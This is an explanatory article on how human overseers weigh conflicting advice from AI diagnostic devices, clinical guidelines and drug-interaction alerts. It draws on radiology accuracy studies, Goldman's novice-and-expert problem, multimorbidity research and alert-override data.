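# How human overseers should arbitrate between disagreeing AI advisers

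## What it means to arbitrate between AI advisers

Arbitrating between AI advisers means reaching one decision when several sources of advice, usually including an AI system, contradict each other. An adviser here is anything that recommends an answer or action but does not make the decision, such as an AI system, a written guideline, an automatic alert, a forecast model or a person. The overseer is the person who receives the advice and is answerable for the decision. People have always had to deal with experts who disagree, but AI has made conflicting opinions much easier to collect, since anyone can ask a second chatbot or ask the same one twice.

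In May 2026 Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals, in England, published a test of seven commercial AI devices on 5,235 chest X-rays. *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, an article about the study on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, includes the X-ray of an 86-year-old woman. It showed a Golden S sign, an S-shaped edge in the lung that strongly suggests cancer. Three devices found nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it a collapsed lung segment, and nothing else in its output pointed to cancer. A doctor could not have reached the right answer by choosing among these four results, because none of them identified cancer. The useful part of the advice was the outline, which showed where to look.

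Across all the X-rays, the devices' agreement was 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their sensitivity (the share of real cases flagged) ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, and their specificity (the share of harmless cases left unflagged) ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. Chatbots and similar models also disagree often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites measurements in which pairs of leading models with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38% of multiple-choice test questions.

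Dealing with such a conflict involves three tasks. Surfacing means showing the overseer the disagreement instead of merging it into one answer. The conflict over the 86-year-old's X-ray came to light only because researchers ran several devices on the same image, so a hospital that runs a single device would never see it. Weighing means deciding how much each adviser's opinion should count in that case. Escalation means passing the contested case to a further or more expert judge, such as a senior radiologist. An overseer can do one of these tasks well and another badly, but nobody can weigh or escalate a conflict that the system has hidden by merging the answers. Sasahara and colleagues therefore recommend that a system that presents one reconciled answer should still show a minority answer that warns of a serious risk.

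### Why advisers disagree

Advisers contradict each other for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one is often useless against another.

AI advisers may disagree about facts. Asked whether two drugs interact, one chatbot may answer yes and another no. The question has a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's values, so the sensible response is to look it up in a source that neither chatbot's answer rests on, preferably a good drug database rather than a third chatbot.

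AI advisers may disagree because they received different information. *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* (Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues, 2026) discusses computer-aided readings that conflict because one comes from a mammogram and the other from tomography, which images the breast in slices. In such cases, the overseer should compare the inputs before comparing the advisers. If one chatbot had a patient's full medication list and the other had only today's symptoms, giving both the same file may resolve the disagreement. This doesn't work when the advisers read different kinds of image, so the overseer has to ask which kind could have shown the finding.

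Sometimes the advisers are answering different questions. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, another account of the Sheffield study, reports that all seven devices gave a classification for tumours but only two gave one for cancer, and that the researchers had to standardise the outputs before comparing them. A device without a cancer category cannot report cancer, so the lack of a cancer warning from it is not evidence that the patient is well. An overseer can address this by asking every adviser the same question in the same terms, and by treating any question an adviser did not address as unanswered.

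A conflict can also come from different aims. Every detection device flags X-rays that score above a threshold, and lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Compared with the radiologists' reports, the Sheffield devices added between 10 and 2,039 false alarms. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that a device which sends patients straight to a CT scan should have high specificity, while one that decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first may do better with high sensitivity. Two equally good devices can therefore disagree about a borderline shadow, and no further fact about the shadow will show which threshold was right. The overseer has to decide whether a missed cancer or a false alarm is worse. Different aims do not explain all the variation in the Sheffield study, though.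 A measure of how well each device ranked cancerous X-rays above harmless ones, regardless of threshold, still varied from 0.80 to 0.94, so some devices were better than others. On questions of value, such as whether a policy is fair, Sasahara and colleagues warn that a single reconciled answer can hide legitimate disagreement.

Finally, one model can disagree with itself. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on the next run. If ten runs give seven answers of "yes" and three of "no", the usual remedy is to take the majority answer, which reduces random noise. But on a question that the model gets wrong more often than right, extra runs make a wrong majority more likely. An overseer can't detect this from the split, because a model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 30% of the time produce seven-to-three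 splits equally often. Ten runs are best treated as a careful measurement of one adviser's opinion, and testing that opinion requires a different source.

An overseer seldom knows at the start why the advisers disagree. Comparing the questions and inputs they were given takes little time, and so does running them again, so it makes sense to try these checks before asking an expert to examine the facts.

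### The novice facing two experts

Weighing conflicting advice is hardest for someone who cannot judge the subject. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own that he would trust to settle the matter. A patient whose two chatbots disagree is in this position, whereas a radiologist whose two devices disagree can read the scan herself. Goldman argued that a novice can learn about the speaker without mastering the subject, so he thought the philosopher John Hardwig had been too pessimistic in concluding that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. For example, someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed has some reason to believe a stranger's description of the passing traffic, but he loses that reason if he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold.

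Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that using any of them requires knowledge the novice lacks.

The novice usually cannot check the experts' premises, but he can watch them argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. The main objection is that a polished performance gives the same impression. Goldman himself mentions well-coached witnesses, and Levy expects a prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert unless the expert also debates well.

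**The agreement of other experts.** Numbers seem to count for something, and Goldman works out when they do. Suppose expert X asserts a claim H and expert Y then asserts it too. The novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)

and then by

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false).

Everything that Y contributes is in the lower fraction. If Y repeats whatever X says, both terms of that fraction are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate does not depend on whether H is true. On this reasoning, a guru with a thousand blind followers counts as one opinion. Y can add something without being wholly independent of X, but only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by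 the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Levy objects on more practical grounds. Scientists properly rely on each other's work, and how much reliance is healthy varies by field, so an outsider can hardly tell a sound consensus from one in which scientists are just following each other. AI systems raise the same difficulty, because models that share training data may also share mistakes.

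**Appraisals by third parties** include degrees, professional licences and ratings by other experts. Levy objects that the novice must then decide which appraisers to trust, and that in long-running disputes both sides can produce people with excellent credentials. For medical AI, the nearest thing to a licence is a regulator's approval, which is a poor guide to a device's quality. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three devices for detecting bleeding inside the skull on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. All three had the European CE mark and clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, yet their sensitivities were 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3%. The most sensitive device also had the highest specificity, so a different trade-off between the two cannot explain the gap.

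Experts' interests can bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid, but this is less helpful when both sides have something to gain. Levy points out that many scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, and that a novice cannot easily judge how much these interests bias their conclusions compared with industry money. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is even harder for an outsider to see, because the other experts the novice might consult share it.

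Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will see whether the prediction was right. A novice who watches someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. The main objection is that records are often missing or hard to interpret. A juror, for example, cannot collect the past results of two expert witnesses. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Even a careful test can leave gaps in the record. In the Stockholm study, only Aidoc, the maker of the best device, agreed to be named, so a hospital that owns one of the other two devices cannot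 identify its own product in the results.

Levy concludes that people apply these tests mainly to extend trust they already have. They credit degrees, prizes and successes endorsed by institutions they trust, while their opponents rely on other institutions. This argument is persuasive for public quarrels such as those over climate change, where the parties dispute even what would count as success. It applies less to an overseer of AI devices, because a hospital can run every candidate device on the same scans, establish afterwards which patients were ill, and count the errors. Of the five kinds of evidence, track records are the one that AI advisers make easier to obtain.

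### A worked conflict

An overseer can use a short calculation to turn the advisers' track records into weights. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand. Adviser A, which is right 90% of the time, answers yes, and adviser B, which is right 80% of the time, answers no.

If the true answer is yes, then A is right and B is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If it is no, then A is wrong and B is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The even starting odds cancel out, so the probability that A is right is

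0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69.

A is still the better bet, but B's dissent has cut the confidence that A deserves from 90% to 69%.

The more likely answer doesn't always determine what the overseer should do. Suppose the question is whether a danger is present, and missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the danger has probability p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20p and acting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so acting is better whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the better adviser reports safety and the weaker one reports danger, the probability of danger is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. The overseer should therefore act, even though "safe" is the more likely answer. If both advisers report safety, the probability of danger falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%, and the overseer need not act. A warning from either adviser is therefore enough to justify acting in this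 example, and a system that merged the two opinions into "probably safe" would hide the warning the overseer needed.

The result depends on three assumptions about the advisers and the question:

- *An even prior.* Both answers start out equally likely. In the Stockholm study only 4.5% of the scans showed a bleed. With that starting point, and the same two imaginary advisers, a warning from the weaker one alone leaves the danger at about 2%, below the threshold, while a warning from the better one alone puts it at about 10%, above it.
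- *Equal accuracy on both answers.* Each adviser is as reliable when the truth is yes as when it is no. Real devices rarely are. From the counts that Järlevi and colleagues report, a flag from the Aidoc device multiplies the odds of a bleed by about 86, while an all-clear divides them by only about 10.
- *Independent errors.* A mistake by one adviser does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Where errors are correlated, meaning that the advisers tend to fail on the same cases, their agreement proves less than the multiplication suggests.

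The cost rule assumes that acting averts the danger and that someone can measure the two kinds of error on one scale. The figure of 20 is a value judgement that cannot be derived from an adviser's accuracy.

### Overreliance, underreliance and defaulting

An overseer can have all this information and still use it badly. Overreliance is following incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviors. Trust is an attitude, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of experiments, and someone may distrust a system but still have to rely on it. When two advisers contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so an overseer who sides with the wrong one both overrelies on it and underrelies on the other.

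*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an instance of overreliance. On mammograms that an AI system had wrongly cleared, radiologists who read without the AI had a sensitivity 32% higher than those who read with it. Underreliance could also do harm. In the Stockholm scans, two radiologists, reading one after the other, both missed eight bleeds that at least one device had flagged, and a doctor who dismissed those flags would have missed the bleeds too.

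Defaulting means habitually following the same adviser, or the majority, without examining the case. It is harder to recognise than a plain mistake because it often produces good results. Under the assumptions of the worked example, an overseer who always sides with adviser A will be right in 69% of conflicts, and no other rule based on the two answers alone will be right more often. Yet this overseer ignores every warning that comes only from B, including those that meet the cost threshold for action. On measurement, Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that a person who accepts everything an accurate system recommends may score well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

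Estimates of what people and AI can achieve together sometimes leave out this difficulty. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that adding the Aidoc device to the first radiologist's reading would raise sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% with no loss of specificity. They assumed the radiologist would arbitrate perfectly, accepting every correct flag and dismissing every false one.

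## Conflicting guidelines for patients with several conditions

The radiologists in the Stockholm study had to answer only one question, whether a scan showed a bleed. A family doctor treating someone with five diseases has at least five questions to answer, and often a separate clinical practice guideline to advise on each. A guideline usually covers one disease and recommends when and how to screen for it, investigate it and treat it. Experts write these guidelines and base each recommendation on published research, or on their own opinion where research is lacking.

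In *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025) examined 2,509 recommendations from 18 Canadian guidelines and found that 72% dealt with a single disease. Many of these guidelines were good, with half scoring at least 50% in every category of a standard quality checklist.

The focus is narrow partly because there is little research on how diseases and drugs interact, and trials rarely include older people with several conditions. There are also more possible combinations than any panel could write about. *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines* (Blozik, van den Bussche and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that tracked 46 chronic conditions, which make 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three. Blozik and colleagues suggest starting with the most common combinations.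 In one German study, groups of three drawn from just six conditions covered nearly half of the older people with multimorbidity (two or more long-term conditions).

### One patient, five diseases

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline for one patient. Their hypothetical patient was a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis (worn, painful joints), osteoporosis (weak bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (which makes breathing difficult), all of moderate severity. They combined the latest guidelines for each disease from prominent medical organisations into one plan. Where the guidelines left a choice, they chose cheap generic drugs, the least frequent doses, and drugs that treat more than one disease.

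Even so, the woman ended up with 12 medicines. On a typical day she would take 19 doses at five different times. Once a week she would also take the bone-strengthening tablet alendronate and then sit upright for half an hour. The plan included 14 further activities, such as exercise and checking her feet. Without insurance, the medicines would have cost her $406 a month.

Several parts of the plan worked against each other. She would take naproxen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), for her joints. NSAIDs raise blood pressure and weaken the diuretic, or water tablet, she would take to lower it. They also add to the bleeding risk from the aspirin in her diabetes treatment. The diuretic can raise her blood sugar, though Boyd and colleagues note that experts think this effect is small. Her calcium tablets may reduce the amount of alendronate in her blood.

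The arthritis guideline addressed one of these dangers by recommending a stomach-protecting drug for older patients on certain anti-inflammatories. In her plan this was omeprazole, which at $93.99 a month was the most expensive of the 12 medicines and cost more than eight times as much as the naproxen.

The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline cautioned that some patients with advanced nerve damage in the feet should avoid it. If the woman had such damage, she might not be able to follow both.

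Boyd and colleagues also worried about health systems that paid doctors more for meeting standards based on single diseases. A doctor who left out a drug because it clashed with another could score worse than one who prescribed everything. Such a scheme rewards defaulting, since following each guideline in turn is safer for the doctor's income than examining the case.

### How common the clashes are

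An invented patient can show that guidelines clash, but not how often. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, argue that studies of single, carefully constructed patients probably overstate the problem. They examined 12 national guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). A family doctor and two pharmacists listed every drug that the guidelines recommended for long-term use. They then looked up each drug for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure in the *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference book on medicines. They counted a drug-disease interaction when the book stated that all or most people with another of the conditions should avoid the drug. For kidney disease, they also counted advice to change the dose. They counted a drug-drug interaction when the book classed the combination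 as potentially serious. They also checked whether the three guidelines mentioned each interaction.

| Guideline | Drug-disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Discussed in the guideline | Potentially serious drug-drug interactions | Discussed in the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 1 | 133 | 2 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 0 | 89 | Only bleeding from one class of antidepressants with NSAIDs or aspirin |
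| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 1 | 111 | 0 |

These are counts of possible combinations, and many patients will never encounter one. "Potentially serious" refers to how bad the harm would be, regardless of how likely it is. Only about a fifth of the drug-drug interactions involved a drug that the guideline recommended for nearly everyone with the disease. The drug-disease results are more encouraging, because nearly all of them concern kidney disease. A guideline panel could cover most of them by asking how many of its patients have that condition. About 23% of patients with heart failure had it, compared with 14% of those with type 2 diabetes and 4% of those with depression. The drug-drug interactions can't be covered this way, and Dumbreck and colleagues consider them too numerous for any printed guideline to list.

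The best figures on such conflicts in real patients come from *Therapeutic Conflicts in Emergency Department Patients with Multimorbidity* (Markun, Holzer and colleagues, 2014), which reviewed the records of 166 people whom a Zurich hospital's emergency department had admitted to a medical ward in January 2009. The patients had 6.6 active diagnoses on average. Two junior doctors compared each patient's diagnoses with the treatments that guidelines recommended, and senior doctors graded the conflicts. A conflict was major if one condition absolutely ruled out the treatment for another, as when a patient with a blood clot in the lung needs a drug to stop clotting but also has a bleeding gut, which makes that drug dangerous. A conflict was minor if the patient could have the treatment with precautions.

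They found 239 conflicts, 66 of them major. About half of the patients had at least one conflict, and 29% had a major one. Each additional diagnosis raised the expected number of conflicts by 23%, so a patient with five more diagnoses than another would have about 2.8 times as many. These patients were in hospital, and the rate among people visiting a family doctor may well be lower. But the count also left out every case in which an equally effective treatment would have avoided the conflict. For example, more than 80% of the patients needed drugs for high blood pressure, yet these drugs caused only 28 conflicts because doctors have so many to choose from.

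### Why a vote does not settle the matter

Two guidelines can conflict even when both are right, whereas if two devices disagree about whether a scan shows a bleed, one of them is wrong. An arthritis panel asks what relieves painful joints, and a heart failure panel asks what protects a weak heart. An anti-inflammatory drug can relieve the joints but also strain the heart. The doctor has to decide whether a particular patient with both diseases should take it, which neither panel considered.

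Suppose the doctor decided whether to prescribe naproxen by counting guidelines. For Boyd's patient, one guideline supports naproxen, while the guidelines for blood pressure and diabetes recommend drugs that clash with it, so the count is two to one against it. If she didn't have diabetes, the count would be tied, although her joints would hurt just as much. The result depends on how many of her diseases have guidelines that recommend a clashing drug, which is a poor measure of what she stands to gain or lose from taking naproxen.

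Looking for the less reliable guideline doesn't resolve the conflict either. A heart failure guideline may have an excellent record of keeping patients out of hospital, but that record doesn't show how much joint pain a patient should accept to stay out. Similarly, if a hospital gave each specialty its own AI agent working from that specialty's guidelines, the agents could all be accurate and still recommend incompatible treatments.

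But some conflicts involve a faulty guideline. Boyd and colleagues left one group of anti-inflammatories out of their plan, even though the arthritis guideline discussed them, because newer evidence had raised doubts about their safety, especially for people with heart disease. A doctor should therefore check whether one guideline is out of date before treating the conflict as a choice between two goods.

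### Starting from what the patient wants

In 2016 NICE published a guideline on multimorbidity itself. It recommends a special review for anyone who takes 15 or more regular medicines, and suggests considering one for people who take 10 to 14, a group that would include Boyd's patient. The doctor first explains that the review is meant to improve quality of life, then finds out how much trouble the diseases and the treatments each cause. The doctor then asks what matters most to the patient, such as staying independent, avoiding a stroke or living longer. They go through the medicines only after this, and agree on a written plan, which may include stopping some of them and should name who will coordinate the care.

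The guideline gives one example that applies to alendronate, the bone tablet. Once a patient has taken a drug of this type for three years, there is no consistent evidence that another three years will help or that stopping will do harm, so NICE recommends that doctors discuss stopping it. If a woman on 12 medicines stopped taking it, she would have one fewer to take and would no longer need to sit upright for half an hour each week.

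*The Ariadne principles* (Muth, van den Akker and colleagues, 2014) proposes a similar method. The doctor first lists the patient's conditions and treatments and checks for interactions between drugs, between drugs and diseases, and between diseases. If the treatments together would do more harm than good, or if their goals compete, the doctor and patient set priorities. They then agree on realistic goals, preferably with a date by which each treatment should have shown a benefit, and review the plan on those dates or when the patient's health changes.

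The first step can reveal conflicts that nobody has noticed. Muth and colleagues describe Mr P, a man with Parkinson's disease, asthma, diabetes and heart disease who came to his doctor with a cough. The cough might have been a sign that his Parkinson's was getting worse, or it might have come from his asthma, which the beta-blocker he took for his heart could have aggravated. By then he was taking 14 oral drugs and two inhalers.

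Mr P's story also shows a difficulty with escalation. A specialist Parkinson's unit changed all his medication, and he left with less stiffness and less coughing. But amantadine, one of the drugs he received there, stopped him from passing urine. He already had an enlarged prostate, and he needed a catheter until the doctors stopped the drug. Passing a contested case to a specialist may bring in another adviser who concentrates on one disease, which is a good reason to accept Muth and colleagues' view that a family doctor should remain in charge of the patient's overall care.

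Both methods rest largely on agreement among experts about good care. The Ariadne principles came out of a workshop with 19 participants, followed by comments from 24 family doctors and other experts. Bower (2014), in *Better management of multimorbidity*, welcomed them but raised concerns about setting goals with patients, getting doctors to adopt new practices and the state of the evidence. Doctors also lack the time to discuss every conflict with patients, so they will have to choose which ones to discuss. Scherer and Burgers (2024), in *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, cite a simulation in which an American family doctor with 2,500 typical adult patients would need up to 27 hours per working day to apply all the relevant guidelines.

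### An anti-inflammatory for a patient with heart failure

Muth and colleagues mention a patient with heart failure and rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease of the joints. An NSAID may ease the pain, but it can make the body retain fluid, which may worsen the heart failure.

The doctor should first look for a treatment that avoids the conflict. Markun and colleagues give the example of a diabetic with severe kidney failure, who cannot take the usual drug, metformin, but can use insulin. For the arthritis patient, the doctor could try a different kind of painkiller or physiotherapy. If one of these works as well, the doctor does not have to choose between relieving the joint pain and protecting the heart.

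If nothing else works, the doctor has to compare the likely benefit with the likely harm. Muth and colleagues explain this with a graph on which a treatment becomes worthwhile once the patient's disease is severe enough for the benefit to exceed the harm. The same idea fits in a short formula. Let R be the chance of disabling pain without the drug, k the fraction of that risk which the drug removes, and H the chance that the drug puts the patient in hospital with heart failure. Let w be how many times worse the patient considers the hospital stay than the pain. The drug is worth taking if

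k × R > w × H.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of disabling pain is 60%, the drug halves it, and the drug causes a hospital stay in 5% of patients. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. For a patient who considers the hospital stay three times as bad as the pain, the right side is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so that patient should take the drug. For a patient who considers it ten times as bad, the right side is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, so that patient should refuse. The two have the same diseases and face the same risks, so no improvement in either guideline could produce one answer that suits both.

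Suppose the first patient also has kidney disease, which triples the chance of harm to 15%. The right side rises to 0.45, and the drug is no longer worth taking. Kidney failure often raises the risk of harm because it narrows the range of doses that are both safe and effective. A second disease can also reduce a drug's benefit. According to Muth and colleagues, cholesterol-lowering statins work less well for people on dialysis for kidney disease.

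The patient can supply w, but k and H must come from research, and guidelines rarely provide them. Tseng and colleagues found that 66% of the Canadian recommendations gave no information about health outcomes. Fewer than 1% gave either the number of people a doctor must treat for one to benefit or a measure of cost-effectiveness. NICE refers doctors to a separate database of treatment effects.

When the figures are missing, the patient can try the drug cautiously instead, perhaps for two weeks, watching for swollen ankles and sudden weight gain, and then decide with the doctor whether the relief is worth it. If a patient is unsure that a treatment for symptoms helps, NICE likewise recommends reducing or stopping it and then reviewing the result.

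The patient's priorities cannot settle every conflict between guidelines. They do not change how likely a treatment is to cause harm, and a patient who arrives unconscious with a clot in the lung and a bleeding gut can't state any. Muth and colleagues also warn that doctors have preferences of their own, some of them driven by fear of legal or financial trouble. A doctor who reports only a drug's risks is in effect choosing for the patient.

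### Software that looks for clashes

A computer can do part of this work if someone first turns the guidelines into rules it can process. For the arthritis patient, one rule would be "if arthritis, give an anti-inflammatory" and another "if heart failure, do not give an anti-inflammatory". The program applies every rule to the patient's record and finds that these two cannot both be followed. It may then propose a change, such as a different drug, a lower dose or an additional protective drug.

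Logic alone cannot determine which rule should give way, so a person has to supply the grounds for choosing. Experts can write criteria for merging guidelines in advance, as in a system described in *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity*, a 2015 review. The review found few studies relative to the need, and most of the systems studied were built around one main disease. Another option is argumentation, the technique in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (2019). An argumentation program treats recommendations as arguments, records which ones attack which others, and works out which can stand together. A ranking of the patient's goals can decide whether an attack succeeds. If the patient puts pain relief first, the argument for the painkiller may survive the heart failure guideline's objection.

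More recent work uses AI to read the guidelines as well. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) combines AI agents, which extract rules and medical terms from the text, with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The paper tests this approach on 12 Chinese guidelines. Its main test case is SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs used for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease.

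The heart guidelines recommend four kinds of drug for heart failure, and the kidney guidelines recommend three for protecting the heart and kidneys. The main difference is that only the heart list includes a beta-blocker. Its absence from the kidney list is not a recommendation against it, though a program could report the difference as a conflict. A patient with both diseases may need the longer list, provided that the doctor checks it for interactions. The guidelines also set different limits on how poor a patient's kidney function can be before a drug becomes unsuitable, because the panels wrote them at different times while the evidence was changing. This disagreement is factual, so the doctor should look at the newer evidence before asking about the patient's priorities.

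A program's warnings also depend on which reference work it uses to define a clash. Dumbreck and colleagues found that official prescribing information for the antidepressant amitriptyline ruled it out for anyone who had ever had a heart attack, whereas the *British National Formulary* ruled it out only during the immediate recovery period. Programs built on these two sources would give opposite answers about a patient who had a heart attack ten years ago. If a program reports every possible clash, doctors learn to dismiss its alerts. Muth and colleagues consider such tools useful but incomplete unless someone judges which interactions matter for the patient.

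Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity* that they knew of no uniform standard for using guidelines for patients with several conditions. They set out to develop one, and by May 2025 had drafted a 12-step decision graph.

### Whether patients do better

It is easier to test whether a method finds conflicts between guidelines than whether it improves patients' lives. The largest trial of the patient-centred approach, reported in *Management of multimorbidity using a patient-centred care model* (Salisbury, Man and colleagues, 2018), had disappointing results. It recruited 1,546 patients with at least three types of chronic condition from 33 practices in England and Scotland. At 16 of the practices, chosen at random, patients were to have a full review every six months. A nurse asked which problems mattered most to them,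 a pharmacist reviewed their medicines, and a named doctor agreed on a plan with them. The other practices carried on as usual, mostly with separate reviews for each disease.

After 15 months the two groups had the same quality of life. The difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02) on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. The researchers had designed the trial around a smallest worthwhile difference of 0.074, measured on an older version of the questionnaire, so they probably did not miss a benefit of that size. The reviews also did not reduce the burden of illness or treatment, but patients did report that their care was better suited to them as individuals.

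*How to Improve Healthcare for Patients with Multimorbidity and Polypharmacy* (del Cura-González, López-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) reports a Spanish trial that tested the Ariadne principles more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 117 family doctors either to continue as usual or to take a four-week online course and then hold a structured interview with each patient. The 593 patients were aged 65 to 74 and took at least five drugs. Assessors who did not know which group a patient was in scored each medicine from 0 to 18, with higher scores for less suitable prescriptions, and added up each patient's scores. The total improved more in the trained doctors' group, by 2.42 points after six months and 3.40 after a year. Quality of life, side effects and use of health services did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers advise caution because there is little evidence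 that a change of this size benefits patients.

Smaller studies are only slightly more encouraging. *The CARE Plus study* gave patients in very deprived parts of Glasgow longer appointments and more support, and improved one of three measures of well-being among 152 participants. *Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions* (Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024) compared two American clinics with 264 patients in all. At one, staff helped patients name their goals and the care they were willing to accept, and doctors used these to decide between conflicting recommendations. At that clinic, 73% of patients reported sharing in decisions about their prescriptions, compared with 52% at the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pandemic had forced the researchers to halve their planned enrolment, so the study could easily have missed a real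 effect.

Ordinary care may already include some arbitration, which could explain these results. Boyd and colleagues noted that doctors adjust guideline recommendations to each patient, so the trials may have compared formal arbitration with informal arbitration. The trials also tested whole packages of care, and a conflict between two drugs was only one of many things a review might cover. The trials provide little support for the claim that asking patients about their priorities makes them healthier. The argument for asking is that the choice between more pain and a higher risk of hospital depends on how much the patient minds each, which a guideline panel cannot know.

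## Drug alerts that doctors learn to ignore

Many hospitals already run software that checks for clashes whenever a doctor prescribes a drug. It checks one order at a time and doesn't reconcile whole guidelines, but researchers have tracked doctors' responses to it for more than twenty years and found that they usually don't follow its advice.

### How an alert works

When a doctor enters an order, the program checks it against the patient's record, which may include other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. It applies rules that the hospital has written or bought from a supplier. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how this works for allergies at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The program raises an alert if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy.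 It also raises one for a drug of the same class, such as codeine for a patient allergic to morphine, and for some drugs only loosely related to the one in the record.

The alert halts the order. The doctor can accept the advice, or override it and proceed by choosing a reason from a list. Other hospitals make overriding easier or harder. At the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the warning appears as a line of text beside the order and the doctor can simply carry on. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where doctors must enter a password to override an alert.

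### What an override rate can reveal

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. They approved between 29.4% and 100% of them. The approval rate was never below 63.4% for allergy alerts, but it ranged from 0% to 95% for alerts about two interacting drugs. Reviewers within a study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so careless grading is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The studies differed in their hospitals, alerts and criteria.

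Two of the studies show that override rates alone can mislead a manager about which doctors wrongly dismiss more alerts. In one, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts for intensive care patients, and reviewers approved 88.8% of those overrides. In the other, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for outpatients with poor kidney function, but reviewers approved 29.4% of those overrides. Out of every 100 alerts, the intensive care doctors wrongly dismissed about 10 and the outpatient doctors about 55.

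Doctors can also override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 60% of the overrides, the doctors selected as their reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended, so the alert had worked if they did so. In another 13%, they gave no reason.

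*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) provides one of the largest counts, covering 18 months of orders from the Seoul hospital's emergency department. The 611 doctors there received 102,887 alerts, about 14 for every 100 orders, and overrode 63.8% of them. Doctors did not have to click anything to dismiss an alert, so the researchers counted an override whenever a doctor completed the order without making the relevant change. The data therefore do not distinguish doctors who never noticed an alert from those who considered it and disagreed.

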